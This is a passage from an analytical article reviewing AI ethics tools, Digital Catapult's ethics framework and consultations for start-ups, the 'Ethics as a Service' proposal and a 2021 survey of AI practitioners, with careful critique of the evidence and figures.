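The second finding was that few tools helped developers assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer its effects on society. The paper calls this "an individual focus", which is confusing, since the criticism is that the tools neglect both individuals and society. Almost no tools were listed for the deployment stage. There was also a shortage of tools that protect users' autonomy. Designers tended to assume that a prediction was the same as a decision, and there was little research on how people turn predictions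 into decisions.

Their best example concerns counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what change would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a lender's system rejects a woman earning £40,000 because of her sex, though it would have accepted a man on the same salary. If it would also have accepted her at £50,000, the lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have changed the decision. It could also truthfully say the same of a smaller loan or more collateral, and none of these explanations would reveal the discrimination.

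The problem here is that the lender chooses the explanation. An auditor could run a counterfactual test too, by changing only the applicant's sex and seeing whether the decision changed. That test would still miss a system that had no record of her sex but penalised something closely linked to it, such as a career break.

In the revised preprint, Morley and colleagues thought it unlikely that counterfactual explanations would "do anything" to make such systems easier for the public to interpret. The journal version calls these explanations important for many reasons but probably not sufficient. The later assessment is fairer, since an applicant who knows what income she needs has something to aim for.

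The third finding was that most of the tools were hard to use. They came with little practical guidance, and even those with free code often had limited documentation and required a lot of skill. The authors write that because nobody had tested the tools properly in real products, nobody could show that they worked, so companies had no clear business case for paying to improve them. The workshop paper describes the tools' readiness for widespread use as "mostly low". This rating is an informed judgement, since neither paper reports a trial of the tools or a score for each one.

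### Recommendations and limits

"From What to How" calls on researchers to develop a common language, evaluate the existing tools, and share software and results openly. It also calls for worked examples that follow one principle through every stage of a project, tools that give the people affected a real part in the design, and business models that reward companies for investing in ethics.

The business models look hardest to achieve. Morley and colleagues admit that the first company to do everything properly might lose out to its competitors, but they don't propose a specific incentive. Kinsey's answer to the Lords about ethical investing had left a similar question open.

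In the meantime, developers were to keep checking whether they still followed their original principles, and whether they still should. Otherwise a principle could appear in the business case but be "coded out" before launch. The paper called for "make haste slowly" to replace "move fast and break things", a motto Kinsey thought the industry was already leaving behind.

Kinsey and her co-authors acknowledged the review's limits. It covered only machine learning, and its question was so broad that they were certain to have missed many tools. They excluded tools made for a single industry, and they couldn't see most of what companies had built for their own use or for consulting clients. Real projects also don't move neatly from one stage to the next, so a developer who had started building might look at the grid and wrongly conclude that it was too late to consult anyone. The team also didn't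 know whether using the tools would make AI any easier to govern.

### Later use and criticism

Erich Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, reviewed the 106 references in 2023 and sorted them by the kind of help they offered. Prem counted 137 approaches, of which 39% were algorithms or software. More than half dealt only with privacy, fairness or explainability. Prem found little for deployment and a clear lack of approaches for monitoring, although the original typology had listed a privacy audit for the monitoring stage.

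Prem presents this as confirming the earlier findings, but it uses the same references, so it isn't independent confirmation. Prem counted 22 references on privacy, 21 on fairness and 18 on explainability, which complicates the claim about explicability. Explicability has the most references only if it also includes the 12 on accountability and four on transparency, as it probably would under Morley and colleagues' broader definition.

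Prem also doubted that the requirements were specific enough. A developer told to provide "interpretability" still doesn't know what to build. Prem attributed the gaps to engineers treating fairness as a property of the model, which they can adjust, when it also depends on how people use the system. Prem had to leave out two references because they were no longer online.

The typology was always meant to become a searchable online database. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) built something close to this in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*. They removed tools no longer available, added newer ones, and put the result on a free, searchable website organised by development stage, with a page for self-driving cars. Their published list of what they took from the typology has only "N/A" under autonomy.

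In January 2024 Hladikova and colleagues emailed a survey about their tool to 40 self-driving car companies and received nine responses. All nine respondents found the tool relatable, but only three said they would adopt it. Three said they wouldn't, and the rest apparently didn't answer. Nine responses are weak evidence about an industry, especially since the people most interested in ethics were probably the most likely to reply. The comments are more useful. Respondents wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples, much as Morley and colleagues had recommended in 2019. Hladikova and colleagues also warn that their tool could encourage "superficial compliance".

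A related concern is that developers adopt ready-made tools uncritically and keep ethical reflection to a minimum. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, a draft from August 2025, attributes this concern to the philosophers Sina Fazelpour and David Danks.

Morley and colleagues had seen this danger. They wrote in 2019 that developers shouldn't feel obliged to complete a task from every box, because that "only promotes ethics by 'tick-box'", and they criticised such tools at greater length in 2021. But they also wrote in the 2019 paper that one of the main aims of the tools is "to remove friction from applied ethics". This conflicts with pro-ethical design, which depends on some friction because people have to stop and decide. Despite their advice, a grid of 35 boxes also looks a lot like a checklist.

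Ratti thinks critics often blame the wrong people. In this view, the makers of fairness software only have to build a chosen value into a system, and other ethicists should argue about which value to choose. The dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows why people have to choose between two measures of fairness even though software can calculate both. Its maker argued that it was fair because a given score meant roughly the same risk for black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica objected that black defendants who didn't reoffend were more likely to have been labelled high-risk than white defendants who didn't.

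Ratti's division of labour could work in a large company, or in an industry where a regulator sets the standard. Start-ups in the Garage could at least discuss the choice with the Garage's ethics committee. In a small company without that kind of help, the developer who installed the software would probably make the choice.

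## Ethics as a Service and the survey of AI practitioners

The ethics committee that advised start-ups in the Garage dates from July 2018. Digital Catapult (2018) described it as an independent body with two parts. A steering board would oversee principles and tools, and a working group, later renamed the advisory group, would meet the start-ups. Floridi chaired the committee, and its other members included Wendy Hall, the lawyer William Blair, Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute and Shahar Avin, who studied existential risks at Cambridge.

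That September, Digital Catapult (2018) released the committee's first Ethics Framework. It offered the framework to start-ups first, calling them "perhaps the hardest testing ground for ethical tools" because they have little time for abstract discussion. They also have few old systems to rebuild, so they can adopt good habits early. Digital Catapult's chief executive, Jeremy Silver, thought enforceable rules might put companies off the subject at such an early stage.

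The committee could therefore advise start-ups but not overrule them. Starting with the Garage's sixth cohort, two advisers met each new company and told it that they weren't there to judge it or remove it from the programme. More than 35 companies had been through a consultation by April 2020, according to Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020). The advisers believed that companies spoke more openly because the consultations weren't pass or fail.

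Many companies thought they had dealt with responsible data use once they complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Others tried to skip the subject because they held no personal data. Some had gone further. At one manufacturing site, managers had to notify workers they added to an application and get their consent. The advisers pointed out that a worker who fears the consequences of refusing isn't really free to refuse.

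### From a principle to a tool

A later edition of Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) has 79 questions under seven headings. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) describe the framework as having four levels: the five principles, seven interpretations of them, the questions, and practical tools. Kinsey is the fourth of that paper's six authors.

Justice shows how the levels connect. Suppose a company makes software that detects pedestrians for self-driving vehicles:

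1. Principle: justice, which the authors gloss as promoting prosperity and preserving solidarity.
2. Interpretation: "Promote diversity, equality and inclusion."
3. Questions: the company considers whether it has a way to find out if its product could harm particular groups, and whether it has examined its data for bias. The ethics committee often raised a relevant example, vehicle systems that work best on white faces and bodies.
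4. Tool: the company runs Aequitas, free software that compares a model's errors across groups, to see whether its system misses darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

The company would need test images labelled by skin tone to use the tool. Someone would also have to decide what to do about any difference the tool revealed.

Other principles fit the levels less well. Autonomy has only one interpretation, "Be open and understandable in communications", but a person can fully understand a system and still have no way to refuse it. The question of whether people can remove themselves from a dataset seems closer to autonomy, yet it falls under non-maleficence.

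The committee probably wrote the seven headings first and matched them to the five principles afterwards. Digital Catapult says the headings came from earlier publications, and its reading list doesn't include the paper in which Floridi and others set out the five principles. That paper came out about two months after the first version of the framework.

Kinsey may well have helped with the framework as a member of staff, but no published source shows that she wrote it or ran the consultations. She isn't on the committee's 2018 membership list or on the longer one that Digital Catapult published in May 2020. The framework credits the committee, and the 2020 report on the consultations doesn't name her.

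Two pieces of evidence point the other way. In December 2019, Kinsey gave a workshop talk for Morley and colleagues on the typology, and her speaker biography calls her Digital Catapult's "lead technologist for AI" and says she helped organisations build AI responsibly. She is also one of six authors who later called the framework "our own", but that phrase covers the whole group, including Floridi, so it doesn't establish what Kinsey did.

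### What was wrong with the tools

In "Ethics as a service", Morley and colleagues criticise translational tools, which are the methods, checklists and software meant to turn an ethical principle into a design decision. They give Digital Catapult's framework as an example. The paper bases its argument on other people's research and includes no new experiment.

"Ethics as a Service" repeats the 2019 paper's complaint that hardly anyone has tested the tools that developers use to judge their software. A company can also pick whichever tool suits it, much as a lender can choose among counterfactual explanations, and this makes ethics washing easier.

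Many tools also diagnose a problem without prescribing a remedy. A program may show that a dataset is biased but leave the team to work out whether to collect more data, change the model or drop the project. This criticism is only partly fair, because a tool that prescribed the same remedy everywhere would be too strict, the opposite fault, which "Ethics as a Service" identifies in other tools. Sometimes the team mainly needs to know who has the authority to decide. Start-ups that used the framework asked to know this, since the person who checks the data often isn't the one who does the hiring.

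The authors' last complaint is that developers treat a tool as a one-off test, which they pass and then forget. This can leave a company with a false sense of security. The authors would have companies review their ethics at three stages:

- Validation: is the company building the right system?
- Verification: is it building the system in the right way?
- Evaluation: does the system still work as it should after launch, and could it be better?

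They add that Digital Catapult offered its framework together with consultations, which could make up for some of these weaknesses. They ask readers to remember this "so that we do not appear too critical". The point is reasonable, but three of the six authors worked for Digital Catapult at the time.

### A model borrowed from cloud computing

The paper proposes an alternative, Ethics as a Service, which divides ethical responsibility between an AI company and an independent board. It explains the idea by comparison with three ways of renting computing over the internet. With Software as a Service, such as webmail, the provider runs everything and the customer uses the program. With Infrastructure as a Service, the provider supplies servers and storage, and the customer controls what runs on them. With Platform as a Service, which is in between, the provider looks after the operating system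 and storage, and the customer builds its own software on top.

Ethics as a Service follows the platform model:

| Task | Internal responsibility | Shared responsibility | External responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Board | Outside body |
| Define each principle for the product | Company | Company, using the board's process | Outside body |
| Pick the tools | Company | Company, from the board's approved list | Outside body |
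| Review the product at the three stages | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Audit the result | Company | Board | Outside body |

The name was already in use. In a footnote, "Ethics as a Service" distances its proposal from those of Google and other large companies that were offering to check customers' AI for "ethical integrity". The paper's version depends on discussion, and the board would have to negotiate the code with the people and businesses that the AI might affect.

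"Ethics as a Service" favours a shared model because it sees problems with both internal and external auditing. Internal auditors can see all the code and data, but they may not want to criticise a profitable product. External auditors are more independent, but they often arrive after launch and may lack access, expertise or computing power. Relying on them could also teach a company's staff that ethics is somebody else's job. In practice, companies and other organisations used almost all AI ethics tools internally, without outside oversight, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a review by Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman.

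One part of the proposal conflicts with the paper's own critique. The board is supposed to approve a range of "proven-effective" tools, but "Ethics as a Service" had just explained that almost none had been properly tested. A strict board would therefore start with a nearly empty list. The paper urgently calls for research on this.

### A hypothetical lender

A hypothetical start-up screens loan applications for banks. Its board consults borrowers, rejected applicants and lenders, then writes a code of ethics that includes justice. The start-up decides that, for its product, justice means approving similar shares of the men and the women who would repay their loans. It then chooses a fairness program from the board's list.

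Before launch, the staff test the model on old loans that borrowers repaid. The model would have approved 80% of the men but only 70% of the women, largely because it penalises career breaks. When the staff remove that penalty, the gap shrinks to three percentage points, but the model also approves a few more people who would default. The start-up accepts the extra defaults and publishes who made the decision and why. Six months later, the board's audit finds that one bank has begun using the scores to set interest rates, a use nobody had reviewed.

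This is better than leaving everything to the start-up. The start-up couldn't quietly switch to a more lenient code or pick an unapproved tool, and outsiders could read its reasons. The audit also caught a change that a single test before launch would have missed.

A start-up with only three months' money left might resist if the board wanted to withdraw its system. "Ethics as a Service" calls for a way to shut down a system that breaches the code, but it doesn't say who could force a company to do so, or who would appoint or pay the board. It defines independence as not being employed by the AI company, a standard that financial auditors meet even though the companies they audit pay their fees.

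The board would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be auditing a company that had followed the board's code and used tools from its list. If an approved tool had missed discrimination against women, the board would have to admit its own mistake. A separate auditor, paid from a common fund and free to publish its findings, would be more convincing. Ethics as a Service reduces the company's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

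### What the pilot produced

When the paper came out, Digital Catapult was already running a partial pilot, made up of the framework, the consultations and the ethics board. The paper mentions no audits in the pilot, and Digital Catapult had said that its framework wasn't meant to be an audit. The pilot therefore left out audits, the part of the proposal that would have given the board most influence.

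The paper reports no results, and Digital Catapult doesn't appear to have published any for the pilot itself. The closest evidence is the companies' feedback in the 2020 report. They said the framework raised issues they hadn't considered, but they wanted more help deciding which to tackle first. Many asked for a checklist, which the committee wanted to avoid. Some start-ups had turned down projects they thought would be unfair, though the report doesn't show that the advisers persuaded them to do so.

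Digital Catapult also offered some companies a year-long "deep dive". By April 2020 two companies had finished one and six more were under way. Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) describes the experience of Loomi, a company of about ten people that made an AI assistant for sorting email and news. An ethics adviser gave Loomi recommendations with deadlines. For example, Loomi was to explain its technical terms within a month. It was also to plan, before launching more widely or changing its business model, for what would happen to users' data if the business failed.

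The review found a flaw in the training data for Loomi's prototype. Loomi had used the emails of about 150 people from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and these covered corporate jargon but included too little informal writing. Loomi added a "why am I seeing this?" button to its recommendations.

The business results are harder to interpret. Loomi's accuracy rose from 60–70% to 98%, but this followed a redesign of how the software organised knowledge, which the company might have made anyway. Digital Catapult also reports "an increased 45% conversion rate" for website visitors, but doesn't say whether the rate rose to 45% or by 45%. It admits that better communication may not have been the only cause. Loomi's founder gave the deep dive 10 out of 10, but the case study doesn't measure whether users were better off.

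Digital Catapult later ran workshops that each introduced a tool for one area of ethics, with peer mentoring sessions where start-ups could discuss the tool, according to its *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*.

### Asking the practitioners

All this work had assumed that people building AI knew about its ethical problems and wanted to solve them. "Operationalising AI ethics", published in November 2021, was an attempt to check that assumption. Kinsey is the second of six authors, and this time Morley and colleagues say who did what, which gives the clearest record of Kinsey's contribution to any of the group's research on ethics. Kinsey, Elhalal and Morley conceived the paper, and Morley wrote the survey, designed the interviews and drafted the text.

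The team collected 54 survey responses and held six interviews. In the survey, 91% of respondents called it very important to design AI products ethically. Far fewer had much help in doing so:

| Resource | Had used or had access | Would find useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical design specifications | 13% (about 7 people) | 28% (about 15) |
| Code of conduct | 20% (about 11) | 24% (about 13) |

Only 6%, about three people, had used external audits. The paper concludes that the AI ethics community wasn't meeting practitioners' needs. The gap for design specifications fits that conclusion but amounts to eight people. Nearly three-quarters of respondents didn't say specifications would be useful, so demand was weaker than the 91% might suggest.

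Respondents' companies most often claimed to follow privacy and security (41%) and least often autonomy and solidarity (7%). The authors infer that practitioners act mainly because of the law, since data protection rules require companies to bear the cost. This is plausible, but the survey supports it only indirectly. Respondents most often named better social impact (46%) and consumer trust (43%) as benefits of ethical design.

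Respondents disagreed about who should be responsible. About a quarter chose everyone involved, while 13% chose the executive team. Respondents said they felt fairly comfortable raising concerns, but interviewees said the opposite. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had pushed out in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

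The survey paper recommends building ethics into work that developers already do. A project-management program such as Jira could prompt a team with specific questions at specific stages, making an ethics review as routine as a code review. This would help developers who forget or lack time, but not those whose manager ignores the answers. Some interviewees went further and suggested requiring AI companies to insure themselves against ethical harms, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect them.

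### How far the figures can be trusted

The survey can't show how common these views were among AI practitioners. The researchers used snowball recruitment, spreading the link through social media and mailing lists, so people already interested in ethics were probably more likely to answer. All six interviewees worked in the UK, and the team found the start-up interviewees through the Garage, where companies already received ethics advice. The researchers call the results those of a pilot study and warn that some participants may have misunderstood the questions or given the answers they thought the team wanted.

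Some of the percentages are based on very few people. Of the 17 respondents who thought ethical design added costs, 14 (82%) said it also improved consumer trust.

The figures for employers are also inconsistent. The paper lists 15 respondents from start-ups, six from small and medium-sized companies, nine from large corporations and ten from mainly public-sector organisations. These add up to 40, leaving 14 of the 54 respondents unaccounted for. Elsewhere the paper gives the start-up share as 36%, but 15 is 28% of 54 and 38% of 40. These discrepancies don't affect the main results, but they make the sample harder to assess.

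Both 2021 papers disclose ties to Digital Catapult. Floridi chaired its ethics board, and Kinsey, Elhalal and Francesca Garcia were employees at the time of writing. Digital Catapult also partly funded Morley's work on applied AI ethics, including work on the survey. Because it gave ethics advice to start-ups, it had an interest in evidence that practitioners wanted more of it. The ties don't make the findings wrong, and the authors criticised their own tools along with others, but a survey by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

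External auditing has advanced furthest at the largest AI companies. By late 2026, outside evaluators such as METR had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic but still depended on the companies for access.
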